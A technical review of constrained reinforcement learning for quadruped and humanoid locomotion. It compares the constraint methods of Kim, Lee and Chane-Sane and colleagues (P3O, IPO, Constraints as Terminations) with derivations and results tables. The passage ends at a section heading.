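Kim and colleagues trained policies for six quadrupeds (Raibo, Hound, Mini-cheetah, Unitree's Go1 and two versions of ANYmal) and the two-legged Atlas. The robots weighed 11 to 135 kg. For each robot, they first trained a teacher policy under the constraints, using information that only a simulator can provide, such as ground friction. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher from the robot's own sensors. Training took about 32 hours per robot on one consumer graphics card, and all seven policies met their constraints in simulation.

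Kim and colleagues kept the tracking and smoothness weights at 10 and 0.06 for every robot and changed only the torque weight, which they scaled in inverse proportion to the robot's mass and then adjusted by hand. Relative to Raibo, the manual adjustment ranged from a factor of 0.2 for Atlas to 6 for Mini-cheetah, so scaling by mass alone was not enough. Still, they had to tune only one weight for each robot, whereas a weighted sum of a dozen terms requires tuning many.

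The phrase "tuning only a single reward coefficient" in the paper's abstract refers only to the reward. Kim and colleagues also adjusted the body height range and the budgets for foot clearance and foot height to each robot's size. They gave Atlas a looser slip budget because its feet have a different shape, and chose its hip range after watching videos of the robot. A designer still has to choose these values, but can often measure or guess them because they have physical units.

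To compare the method with ordinary rewards, Kim and colleagues tuned a set of twelve reward terms for Raibo, then applied both approaches to ANYmal C, which weighs about twice as much. They scaled the torque weight by mass and left the other reward weights unchanged. The constrained policy followed commands about as well as it had on Raibo. The reward-only policy followed them poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions, because the penalty for doing so was too small on the heavier robot.

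This supports the claim that constraints transfer better between robots, though the comparison may favour them. If the joint limits came from ANYmal C's own description file, as they did elsewhere in the study, the constraints included information about the new robot that the twelve unchanged weights didn't.

On Raibo, the reward-only policy tracked commands better than the constrained policy, with a mean error of 0.359 against 0.498, but it used more torque. Most of this gap came from the shape of the tracking reward. Kim and colleagues replaced the squared error with a positive exponential term like the one in Rudin and colleagues' reward, which required changing the tracking and torque weights, and the constrained policy's error fell to 0.367.

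A smaller experiment tracked tuning step by step. A simulated quadruped, initially rewarded for moving forward and using little torque, slipped, bumped its legs and did not trot as desired. Fixing these problems took nine rounds with penalties, whose weights rose as high as 10,000, and three rounds with constraints, one for each problem. Each penalty also disrupted earlier improvements. Raising the slip weight to its maximum cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, and adding a strong gait penalty later increased slipping again. This was a single illustrative session, and better initial weights would have shortened the penalty search, but the terms would interfere with each other whatever the starting weights.

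Other tests varied one part of the design at a time. Doubling the weight on torque or smoothness improved that aspect of Raibo's behaviour without violating any constraint. On Mini-cheetah, changing only the rhythm in the gait constraint turned a trot into a bound. Changing the ranges for body height and hip angles made the robot crawl under an obstacle.

Raibo and Mini-cheetah also walked outdoors on stairs, leaves and steep slopes. Over about 25 minutes of recorded walking, Raibo's costs for joint position, speed and torque averaged 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, well below the budget of 0.025. The robot's sensors couldn't directly measure whether it met the other constraints.

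### Five ways to enforce a budget

Lee and colleagues moved fewer requirements into constraints. Their reward kept positive terms for following commands and holding the body steady, along with small terms for body height, torque and joint motion. Constraints replaced the penalties on abrupt commands, body contact, and joint speed, torque and position. All the costs were non-negative, and Lee and colleagues aimed for zero violations.

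They compared five algorithms, each of which changes how PPO improves the policy:

- Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) subtracts $\kappa\max(0, J_C-\epsilon)$ from PPO's objective, where $\epsilon$ is the budget. The penalty is zero within the budget and grows with any excess, at a rate set by the fixed weight $\kappa$.
- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda J_C$, whether or not the robot is over budget. After each update, it changes the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to $J_C-\epsilon$. With a budget of zero, $J_C$ can't fall below the budget, so $\lambda$ can only rise.
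- Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) uses the logarithmic barrier. Lee and colleagues kept the budget fixed and added a separate term that reduces the cost whenever the robot is over it.
- Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO) alternates between two goals. It increases reward when the robot is within budget and reduces cost when it isn't, ignoring reward in the meantime.
- First-Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) works out how the probabilities of different actions should change to improve the reward under the constraints, then trains the network to match them. In practice, this again adds a weighted cost penalty to the objective.

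Lee and colleagues also normalized the reward and cost advantages to the same spread, so that $\kappa = 1$ gives both equal weight whatever their units. An advantage measures how much more reward or cost an action led to than the critic predicted. Their names for the normalized versions of P3O and IPO are N-P3O and N-IPO.

The test task was walking on flat ground with a simulated ANYmal C whose joints had to stay below 6 rad/s. The best runs gave these averages:

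| Algorithm | Reward per episode | Violations per episode | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 | – |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

The constrained policies nearly eliminated violations with little loss of reward. However, the PPO policy had no penalty for excess joint speed, so this comparison doesn't show whether constraints work better than a well-tuned penalty. Violations varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.88 for N-P3O and 1.35 for P3O, so the small differences among the best methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

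The algorithms differ more clearly in how much tuning they need. Without normalization, P3O had 62 violations per episode at $\kappa = 1$ and fewer than one only at $\kappa = 120$, so the designer again had to search for a weight. N-P3O did better on the first try, so Lee and colleagues chose it for their real robot, though the evidence comes from one task.

Kim and colleagues instead found that their version of IPO had a slightly better average reward than P3O, −0.242 against −0.271. IPO also kept costs below their budgets with some margin, while P3O's costs settled right at several budgets and sometimes exceeded them. P3O stops reducing a cost once it is within budget, whereas IPO's barrier continues to push it down gently. The adaptive budget may also explain why IPO did better in Kim and colleagues' tests, since Lee and colleagues found that their own version of IPO was sensitive to the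 choice of budget. Chane-Sane and colleagues later compared their termination method with P3O.

The shape of the cost function also matters. With N-P3O, a cost of 1 for any violation led to 0.53 violations per episode, while a cost equal to the squared excess over the limit led to 2.77. Squaring penalizes small violations very little, since an excess of 0.1 rad/s has a cost of only 0.01. It does discourage large violations, and the average excess fell from 1.02 to 0.64. Gangapurwala and colleagues had used squared costs for joint speed, so a similar trade-off between frequent small violations and rare large ones applied to their policy.

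The revised conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), evaluated five algorithms on three robot models. The numbers above come from the 2023 version.

### Tests on a wheeled quadruped

The 2023 hardware experiments are a fairer comparison, because the PPO policy was trained with penalties for violating the same physical limits. Lee and colleagues ran both policies on a four-legged robot with wheels instead of feet. They set its leg joint limits at 6 rad/s and 75 Nm, about a quarter below what the motors can deliver.

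The robot first drove over a 20 cm block with a commanded speed of 1 m/s. The N-P3O policy slowed down before dropping off the far edge. It exceeded the joint-speed limit twice, briefly, but stayed within the torque limit. The PPO policy sped up before the drop and violated the limits far more. When the robot walked sideways at its maximum speed, the N-P3O policy took longer, slower strides, which reduced joint-speed violations. Its tracking error was 0.276 m/s, against 0.296 m/s for PPO, a difference well within the variation during the test.

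These results suggest that constraints can change how a robot approaches an obstacle, not just weaken its movements. But they come from only a few plotted runs, with no violation rates over repeated trials. A different set of penalty weights might also have produced a more careful PPO policy. Lee and colleagues report that tuning those weights took repeated trial and error, while N-P3O let them control all the costs through $\kappa$. The extra critics added about 0.07 seconds to each policy update, while simulation took roughly 0.74 seconds.

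### Why three negative rewards didn't teach the robots to fall

All three reward terms in Kim and colleagues' main experiments are at most zero, and torque keeps their sum negative even when the robot walks perfectly. If a fall ended the episode and all later rewards counted as zero, falling would always give a higher return than walking. For example, if the final reward of −0.242 is an average per step, walking forever gives a return of about −24 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

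The robots learned to walk anyway. Kim and colleagues don't report what ends an episode, whether a fall incurs a termination penalty, or what value the critic receives afterwards. Something in that unreported setup may have removed the early-termination incentive, so the robots' success doesn't show that constraints remove it.

The episode may have continued after a fall. The tuning session described above gives some support for this. Before a constraint was added, the robot moved forward well despite an average body-contact cost of 0.32, which would be hard to achieve if every such contact ended the episode. However, these contacts included legs touching each other, so a full fall might still have ended it.

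If a robot has to stay in the simulation after it falls, it can't escape the reward by falling. It still fails to follow its command and incurs costs for body contact and for being too low or too tilted. A large termination penalty could also have prevented deliberate falls. The sign of the tracking term doesn't seem to have been decisive, because the robots walked with either a negative squared error or a positive exponential term.

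### How a cost budget can favour falling

Positive rewards don't fully remove the incentive to fall, because a fall can also reduce accumulated cost. Neither paper analyses this effect. The following derivation uses the standard CMDP definition and assumes that both reward and cost stop at a fall.

Suppose a robot has a cost of 0.2 at every step and an accumulated-cost budget of 5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying up forever costs

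$$\frac{0.2}{1-0.99} = 20,$$

which is four times the budget. Falling after 20 steps costs only

$$0.2\,\frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99} \approx 3.6.$$

The robot has satisfied the constraint without becoming any gentler. Any episode of up to 28 steps would do the same.

With a Lagrange multiplier, the policy in effect receives $r-\lambda c$ at each step, which replaces $r$ in the earlier condition for when falling beats walking. If the robot receives a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2 per step, each step becomes a net loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. At $\lambda = 3$, continuing is worth −10, so without a termination penalty the robot does better by falling. In this example, the multiplier brings back the incentive to fall during training, even though the penalty has been moved out of the reward.

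P3O has the same threshold while the robot is over budget, with $\kappa$ in place of $\lambda$. Its penalty falls to zero once episodes are short enough to meet the budget, so falling even sooner doesn't reduce it further. CRPO is more likely to encourage falls because it ignores reward whenever the robot is over budget, so no positive reward can outweigh the reduction in cost from a fall.

Walking gently is a better solution than falling, if the robot can learn it. A robot that lowers its cost to 0.05 per step can stay up forever within the budget and earn a return of 50, while one that falls after 20 steps earns about 9. But an untrained robot can discover falling much sooner than a gentle walk. In Kim and colleagues' main setup, staying up wouldn't even earn a higher return if falls ended episodes, because longer episodes would bring only more negative reward.

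They measure cost differently from this derivation, by averaging it over all the steps in a batch of training data and dividing by $1-\gamma$. If every robot in the batch falls after 20 steps and starts again, the average is still 0.2 per step, so the estimate remains 20. Short episodes alone therefore don't make a policy appear to meet its budget.

The cost critic used by Kim and colleagues could still lead the policy to fall. The measured cost determines how far the policy is over budget, but the critic's predictions help determine which actions the update encourages. Suppose the critic predicts a future cost of 20 for an upright robot, and the algorithm sets the future cost to zero after a fall. An action that makes the robot fall then appears to reduce future cost by almost 20, so the update makes that action more likely. The measured average cost doesn't improve, so the algorithm keeps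 encouraging actions that appear to reduce it. Whether this can happen depends on how the critic treats the end of an episode, which they don't specify.

### Runs with few violations and little reward

Some of Lee and colleagues' unsuccessful runs seem to match this derivation's prediction. Two of the five PPO-Lagrangian settings produced almost no violations (0.02 and 0.06 per episode) but also almost no reward (1.69 and 1.81 instead of about 25). Four of the five FOCOPS settings had the same problem, with rewards between 2.5 and 4.6 and at most 0.11 violations per episode.

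Reward was much lower with the larger multiplier in two of the PPO-Lagrangian runs, which kept the multiplier fixed throughout training. Lee and colleagues list starting values of −0.5 and −1.5 for these runs and use the softplus function to make multipliers positive. If the starting values also pass through softplus, the actual multipliers were about 0.47 and 0.20. The robot received a reward of 25.05 with 4.42 violations per episode under the smaller multiplier, and a reward of 1.81 under the larger one.

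N-P3O didn't collapse even at $\kappa = 1$, probably because its penalty switches off within an update once the predicted cost meets the budget. The Lagrangian penalty keeps pushing costs down after that point, and normalization can strengthen this push when violations are rare because it enlarges even small differences in cost.

Lee and colleagues took their training environment from Rudin and colleagues, where an episode ends if the robot's body touches the ground. If they kept this rule, early falls could explain both the low rewards and the lack of violations. Standing still for the whole episode would also keep the joints slow, but it fits the low rewards less well than early falls do if the comparison used the reward that Lee and colleagues list. Under that reward, a motionless robot gets nearly all of the two points per step for a steady body, out of a maximum of four, whereas the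 total was below a fifth of the normal one.

Lee and colleagues don't explain the low rewards or give the lengths of these episodes. They report that policies settled on poor behaviour too early when constraints applied at full strength from the start. They therefore started $\kappa$ at 0.1 and raised it to 0.2 over roughly 1,700 updates, so that the robot could learn its task before the costs carried more weight. Bohez and colleagues had similarly started with almost no weight on the cost in 2019.

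## Constraint violations as a probability of termination (2024)

Ending an episode at the first violation lets an ordinary learning algorithm handle constraints, but an untrained robot violates them so often that it has almost nothing to learn from. Constraints as Terminations (CaT), by Chane-Sane and colleagues, makes the termination partial. Each violation removes a fraction of the robot's remaining reward, and a larger violation removes a larger fraction.

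### From a budget to a probability

A budget on accumulated cost treats one severe violation and many mild ones alike if they add up to the same total. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted the robot to respect its limits at every step, so they count violations instead of adding up their sizes. Their constraint function $c_i(s,a)$ measures how far an action takes the robot past limit $i$, and it is zero or negative while the robot complies. For the torque $\tau_k$ at joint $k$ of the Solo-12, a light quadruped, the function is $|\tau_k|$ minus 3 Nm. The constraint then becomes

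$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}_{c_i(s_t,a_t)>0}\Big] \le \epsilon_i, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \mathbb{P}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[c_i(s,a)>0\big] \le \tilde\epsilon_i.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, with later steps counting for less. The two bounds differ only by a factor of $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 2.5 discounted violations corresponds to a violation probability of 0.025, the value Kim and colleagues used for most of their limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues compare this form to chance-constrained optimization, a technique from the 1950s for problems where a constraint only has to hold with a given probability.

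CaT then replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, in which $\tilde\epsilon_i$ no longer appears. A designer therefore can't specify a violation rate such as 2.5%. The rate depends on how much reward the policy gains by violating a limit and how much it loses through the resulting terminations.

### Rewards weighted by the chance of survival

The new objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\, r_t\Big],$$

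where $\delta_t$ is the termination probability at step $t$. If the robot complies with every constraint, $\delta_t = 0$ and the objective is the ordinary return. (The product contains one more $\gamma$ than usual, which scales every return by 0.99 and changes no ranking. The calculations below leave it out.) After a violation, the factor $1-\delta_t$ shrinks the reward for that step and all later ones.

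The product is the probability that the episode has not terminated at step $t$ or earlier. CaT multiplies each reward by this probability directly. Drawing a random number at every step and ceasing to count reward with probability $\delta_t$ would give each reward the same weight on average, but would add randomness.

Suppose the reward is a constant $r$ at every step and the termination probability is a constant $\delta$. The return is then

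$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a compliant policy has a return of $100r$. The return falls to about $16r$ if $\delta = 0.05$ at every step, and to about $2.9r$ if $\delta = 0.25$. The losses are this large because the survival probabilities multiply across steps. After one second, or 50 steps, the chance of survival is about 8% at $\delta = 0.05$ and less than one in a million at $\delta = 0.25$.

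Occasional violations reduce the return much less. A robot with a 2.5% chance of a violation at each step, and $\delta = 0.25$ for each violation, has a return of about $61r$. Its return would exceed a compliant robot's if breaking the limit raised its reward per step by more than about 63%, so CaT can still trade off constraints against reward, as penalties do.

Breaking a limit once is worthwhile only if it increases the remaining reward, including the reward for the current step, by a factor of more than $1/(1-\delta)$. The increase has to exceed about 5% at $\delta = 0.05$ and a third at $\delta = 0.25$. At $\delta = 1$ no increase is large enough, because the robot also loses the reward for the step on which it breaks the limit, which it would keep under an ordinary termination.

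These results rely on Chane-Sane and colleagues' assumption that the reward is never negative, which also removes the incentive to terminate early. The method has no accumulated cost that a robot could keep within budget by falling.

### A termination probability relative to the worst recent violation

The termination probability comes from the sizes of the violations:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\Big), \qquad c_i^+ = \max(0, c_i).$$

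Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the worst recent violation of the same constraint, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the maximum termination probability, which the designer chooses. A violation half as large as $c_i^{\max}$ gives half the maximum probability. The clip function caps the ratio at 1 when a violation exceeds $c_i^{\max}$.

Dividing by $c_i^{\max}$ also removes the units. An excess torque in newton-metres and an excess acceleration in rad/s² both become fractions of their own worst cases, so the designer doesn't need weights of very different sizes to make them comparable.

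After each batch of training data, the algorithm moves the estimate towards $w_i$, the largest violation of constraint $i$ in that batch:

$$c_{i,\,\text{new}}^{\max} = \eta\, c_{i,\,\text{old}}^{\max} + (1-\eta)\, w_i.$$

The decay rate $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. In the Solo-12 experiments, a batch held 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, so $w_i$ is the worst violation in about 98,000 steps.

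This makes the price of a given violation change during training. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.3 Nm. Early on, the worst violation might be 3 Nm and the maximum termination probability 0.05, so

$$\delta = 0.05 \times \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.005.$$

Later, the worst violation might have shrunk to 0.5 Nm while the maximum probability has risen to 0.25:

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.15.$$

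The same excess now has thirty times the termination probability. For a robot that otherwise complies and earns $r$ at every step, a single such violation reduces the return by $0.5r$ early in training and by $15r$ later. A robot that exceeds the limit by 0.3 Nm at every step would have a return of about $67r$ early in training and $5.4r$ later.

If the scale stayed fixed at 3 Nm, small violations would still have a low probability of causing termination. For an excess of 0.3 Nm, that probability could never exceed 0.025, even with the higher maximum.

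However, a termination probability measures a violation only relative to other recent ones. If all the robots halved their excess torques, $c_i^{\max}$ would gradually halve too, and the termination probabilities would return to their old values. Training still favors smaller violations, because $c_i^{\max}$ stays fixed while the algorithm evaluates a batch, and a smaller violation then keeps more reward. But the objective keeps changing, so a lower return later in training doesn't necessarily mean that the robot walks worse.

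The scale is also sensitive to extreme values. If the decay rate is 0.95, the current estimate is 0.5 Nm, and a collision pushes one simulated robot's joint 20 Nm over its limit, the estimate jumps to about 1.5 Nm. This cuts the termination probability for a 0.3 Nm excess from 0.15 to about 0.05 for every robot, and undoing 90% of the jump takes about 45 updates. If the algorithm used the batch maximum directly, the probability would drop to about 0.004 but recover at the next update. Chane-Sane and colleagues tried this variant and found training slightly less stable.

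*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo et al., 2024), a follow-up project, trained the Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera. It took the square root of each violation before normalizing it, which made the method less sensitive to extreme values. With a worst violation of 3 Nm, a 0.3 Nm excess then counts as 32% of the worst case instead of 10%. Small violations therefore count more relative to large ones, but the robot gains less from reducing a large violation to a medium one.

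### Several violations at once

The formula takes the largest termination probability across all constraints instead of combining them. If twelve joints exceed their torque limits and each violation alone would give $\delta = 0.05$, the overall termination probability is 0.05. Treating the violations as independent chances of termination would give $1-0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$.

The maximum matters because Chane-Sane and colleagues apply limits to every joint and foot separately, which gives more than 60 constraints. An untrained robot may violate dozens of these at once. If each violation had an independent 0.05 chance of ending the episode, 60 violations would end it 95% of the time, which is almost the same as ending it at any violation. Taking the maximum lets the designer add constraints without raising the highest possible termination probability.

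The drawback is that only one constraint affects the return at each step. If one violation gives $\delta = 0.04$ and another gives 0.03, eliminating the second has no effect on the return until the first falls below 0.03. Different constraints may have the largest $\delta$ at different steps, so each can still influence training. But when a collision gives $\delta = 1$, no other violation on that step affects the return.

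Taking the maximum also makes termination less likely when violations happen together than when they happen separately. Suppose a gait breaks two limits together on every second step, with $\delta = 0.05$ for each. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If it broke the same two limits equally often but on alternating steps, its chance would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The formula therefore favours gaits that concentrate their violations in a few moments, such as the instant a foot lands. It is an open question whether trained robots exploit this.

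### Hard and soft constraints

A designer could choose a different $p_i^{\max}$ for each constraint, but this would bring back a long list of weights to tune. Chane-Sane and colleagues instead divide the constraints into two groups. Hard constraints, which cover knee or body collisions and excessive foot contact forces, have a maximum termination probability of 1 throughout training. All other constraints, including the torque limit, are soft, and their maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

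A hard constraint has a maximum termination probability of 1, but smaller violations cut off only part of the future reward. For example, foot force has a hard limit of 50 N. If the worst recent excess is 100 N, a force of 60 N gives $\delta = 0.1$. Every collision gives $\delta = 1$, because the collision signal is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, and the running estimate of the worst violation can't rise above 1 if it starts at or below 1.

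Starting $p^{\max}$ low for soft constraints lets an untrained robot explore. At $p^{\max} = 0.05$, a robot that constantly commits the worst soft violation still has a return of $16r$, mostly from rewards over roughly the next third of a second. At $p^{\max} = 0.25$, only the next few steps matter. At $p^{\max} = 1$, the robot's return is zero however well it does its task. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard, training failed completely.

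Raising $p^{\max}$ later makes the constraints stricter once the robot has learned to walk and can refine its movements. Over the same period, the normalization also raises the termination probability for small violations, so the probability for a given violation can grow by much more than the fivefold increase in $p^{\max}$.

*Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations* (Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro, 2026) kept the same schedule for a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, but made only the joint position limits hard constraints. It also phased in two of the soft constraints, on how high the feet lift and how far they tilt. These had no effect for the first 20% of training and reached full strength at 70%, while the required foot height rose from 10 to 25 cm. Enforcing them earlier would have hampered exploration, so the designer also has to choose when to phase them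 in.

### What changes in PPO

CaT leaves PPO's update rule alone and changes the data that goes into it. PPO implementations store a done flag for every step, which is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise. After collecting a batch, Chane-Sane and colleagues make three additions:

1. Compute $\delta_t$ for each step from the recorded constraint violations.
2. Multiply each reward by $1-\delta_t$.
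3. Store $\delta_t$ in place of the done flag.

PPO then updates the policy and critic as usual. The critic's target from the first section becomes

$$(1-\delta_t)\,r_t + \gamma\,(1-\delta_t)\,V(s_{t+1}),$$

so the factor $m_t$, previously either 0 or 1, can now take any value in between. The paper's text says to multiply the rewards by $\delta$, but this is a slip. A robot that complied with every constraint would then earn nothing. The paper's pseudocode has the correct factor, $1-\delta$, which also matches the objective.

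The changes take only a few lines of code. Chane-Sane and colleagues used an existing PPO library, rl-games, and had to modify it slightly because it supported only true or false done flags. They needed no cost critics, because the ordinary critic learns to predict the reduced reward.

The same changes work with algorithms other than PPO. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane and colleagues applied CaT in both stages of training. They first trained a policy with PPO and exact information about the terrain, then trained a second policy to work from depth images with a variant of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which stores and reuses old data.

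### Termination without a reset

A termination in CaT doesn't reset the simulator, so even a robot that constantly violates its constraints can continue until its time limit of 10 seconds, or 500 steps.

The data therefore includes what happens after a violation. Suppose a joint's torque falls from 10 Nm to 6 Nm and then to 2.5 Nm over three steps, with a limit of 3 Nm. If the largest recent excess over the limit is 7 Nm and $p^{\max} = 0.05$, the termination probabilities are 0.05, 0.021 and 0. The policy keeps more of the remaining reward each time it lowers the torque, so it gets a signal for how to recover that a yes-or-no termination doesn't provide.

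The step after a collision with $\delta = 1$ can still provide useful data. The actions that led to the collision get no credit for later rewards, but the algorithm evaluates the next action by the rewards that follow it. If the robot's knee is still on the ground, its return stays at zero until it lifts the knee, so an action that gets it back up has a higher value than one that doesn't. Designers can still reset a robot that has fallen, for example to avoid simulating robots lying on their backs, but that decision is separate from how they calculate $\delta$.

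### Task, safety and style

Chane-Sane and colleagues sort everything they want from the robot into three purposes. The task is to follow commanded speeds. Safety constraints protect the hardware and help a policy trained in simulation work on the real robot. Style constraints make the gait look natural. Their settings for the Solo-12 were:

| Purpose | Constraint | Limit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
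| Safety | Collision of a knee or the body | None allowed | Hard |
| Safety | Contact force at each foot | 50 N | Hard |
| Safety | Torque at each joint | 3 Nm | Soft |
| Safety | Speed of each joint | 16 rad/s | Soft |
| Safety | Acceleration of each joint | 800 rad/s² | Soft |
| Safety | Rate of change of each joint target | 80 rad/s | Soft |
| Style | Tilt of the body | 0.1 rad | Soft |
| Style | Hip angle | 0.2 rad | Soft |
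| Style, while moving | Time each foot spends in the air | At least 0.25 s | Soft |
| Style, while moving | Number of feet on the ground | At most 2 | Soft |
| Style, with no command | Joint positions | Default pose | Soft |
| Task (optional) | Error in speed or turning rate | 0.2 m/s or rad/s | Soft |

Many of these limits replace penalties in the reward used by Rudin and colleagues. One replaces the air-time term, which could be negative. Under the constraint, an early landing reduces how much rewards count but can't make any of them negative.

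Chane-Sane and colleagues switch the style constraints off on rough ground. A robot can keep its body within 0.1 rad (about 6°) of level on flat ground, but it has to tilt to climb stairs or a high platform. The policy for rough terrain receives a height scan of 143 points, spaced 8 cm apart in a grid around the robot. When the variance of these heights is below a threshold, the style constraints apply. Otherwise, the algorithm sets their violations to zero, so they have no effect on $\delta$. The robot can then cross an obstacle in any way that stays within the safety limits.

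This switch is easy to build because setting a constraint to zero doesn't change the reward. But the designer has to choose the variance threshold and decide which constraints count as style constraints. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane and colleagues applied the body-tilt and foot-contact limits on flat ground and at the easiest levels of the obstacle courses. Leziart and colleagues kept the style constraints on everywhere because the obstacles were small compared with their humanoid.

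Designers can express even the task as a constraint, as in the last row of the table. The robot then loses future reward whenever its speed error exceeds 0.2 m/s, instead of earning more for tracking the target speed more closely. This version still needs some positive reward for terminations to cut off, but a constant reward at every step would be enough.

### Keeping the reward non-negative

Chane-Sane and colleagues note that adding a constant can make any reward with a lower bound non-negative, so assuming a non-negative reward loses no generality. But the constant also changes how much reward the robot loses at each termination.

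Chane-Sane and colleagues needed such a correction in *SoloParkour*. Their reward was the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, so it became negative when the robot moved backwards. They added a survival bonus of 0.5 at every step and clipped the total at zero. A robot moving backwards at 0.3 m/s then receives 0.2 instead of −0.3, while one moving backwards at 0.8 m/s receives zero. The method thus reuses two of the older repairs, the survival bonus and clipping, although most of the penalties are gone.

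Leziart and colleagues kept a penalty on joint torque in the humanoid's reward, weighted to be about a tenth as large as the tracking reward. A robot that follows its command well still gets a positive total reward, but an untrained one may get almost no tracking reward while using a lot of torque, so its total can be negative unless the code clips it. When future rewards would be negative, terminating the episode raises the return.

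## What the termination method achieved on robots (2024–2026)

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT in simulation on flat ground and then on a real Solo-12 crossing obstacles. Later projects used CaT for parkour and box pushing, and on a two-legged robot and a Unitree Go2. In most of these experiments, the robots learned their tasks and rarely exceeded their limits. Only the 2026 Go2 study compares terminations with penalties on the same limits.

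### Flat ground in simulation

In the first experiment, simulated robots learned to follow speed commands on flat ground without any view of the terrain. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained four policies per method from different random seeds. Each policy trained for 2,000 updates, or about 200 million simulation steps, which took an hour on one graphics card.

| Method | Total tracking reward | Time with any joint above 3 Nm |
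|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 ± 5.8 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 ± 49.5 | 8% ± 1% |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | – |
| ET-MDP | 0 | – |

Both failures fit the problem described earlier, in which an untrained robot breaks some limit at almost every step and keeps too little future reward to learn from. The version with only hard constraints still scales δ with the size of a violation, so this scaling isn't enough by itself.

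CaT collected 15% more reward than N-P3O and spent a sixteenth as much time above the torque limit. N-P3O is the normalized version of P3O that Lee and colleagues had chosen for their wheeled robot. These gaps are larger than the differences between seeds, but the setup may have favoured CaT. Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote their own version of N-P3O, in which costs grow with the size of a violation, but the table reports time spent in violation, not the size of violations. Lee and colleagues had found that a fixed cost per violation led to fewer violations than a squared cost.

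The two methods also solved slightly different problems. N-P3O struggled to converge with constraints on foot air time and the number of feet on the ground, so Chane-Sane and colleagues turned these into rewards for N-P3O. They suggest that CaT learns faster because it combines rewards and constraints in one objective. If so, longer training might narrow the gap. They don't report how they chose N-P3O's penalty weight, which had made a large difference for plain P3O.

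### Solo-12 on an obstacle course

For rough ground, the policies also received a height map and trained for ten hours. On the real robot, this map came from motion-capture cameras and a known layout of the course, so the tests didn't depend on the robot's own vision. Chane-Sane and colleagues again trained four policies per method and gave each policy ten attempts at every obstacle. Each cell below covers 40 attempts and gives the success rate, followed by the share of time any joint exceeded the torque limit.

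| Obstacle | Tracking as a reward | Tracking as a constraint | Style constraints always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform about as high as the body | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

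In the last column, the 0.1 rad limit on body tilt applied even while the robot climbed, and success on the platform fell to 17.5%. The limit was wrong for that terrain, even though it has a clear physical unit.

Keeping the style constraints on at all times also led to more torque violations. One possible reason is that only the largest δ counts at each step, so a torque violation has no effect when the δ for body tilt is larger. Chane-Sane and colleagues don't test this explanation.

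### Why the robot stopped at the stairs

The difference between the first two columns comes almost entirely from the sideways stairs. Without them, the average success rates are 91.7% with tracking as a reward and 92.5% with tracking as a constraint. The policies trained with a tracking reward often did not climb the sideways stairs at all. The height map also shows less of the terrain in the sideways direction.

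Chane-Sane and colleagues hypothesize that policies with a tracking constraint explore unsafe movements more in order to meet it, so they succeed more often but violate more limits. One possible reason is that a robot can earn more than half of the tracking reward by standing still. If the command is 0.5 m/s sideways and the reward has the same form and weights as Rudin and colleagues' reward, a robot that stands still earns 0.37 for speed and the full 0.5 for not turning, or 0.87 per step out of a possible 1.5.

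At a discount factor of 0.99, standing still is therefore worth 87, and a perfect climb is worth 150. Two violations at δ = 0.25 at the start of the climb cut its value by 44%, to about 84, so the robot does better to stand still. A collision with δ = 1 would remove all reward from that step on, so even a moderate risk of hitting a knee on the stairs makes standing still the better choice.

With tracking as a constraint, the same robot exceeds the permitted error of 0.2 m/s by 0.3 m/s whenever it stands still. If that excess is half the worst recent one, δ is 0.125 at every step, and standing still keeps only about 7% of the return. Climbing with two violations now gives a far higher return. A robot that lags behind its command can also commit torque violations with a smaller δ without a further loss, again because only the largest δ counts.

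The robot stops here for much the same reason as it does when an alive bonus is too high. A non-negative reward removes the incentive to fall but not the incentive to stop.

### What the Solo-12 tests leave open

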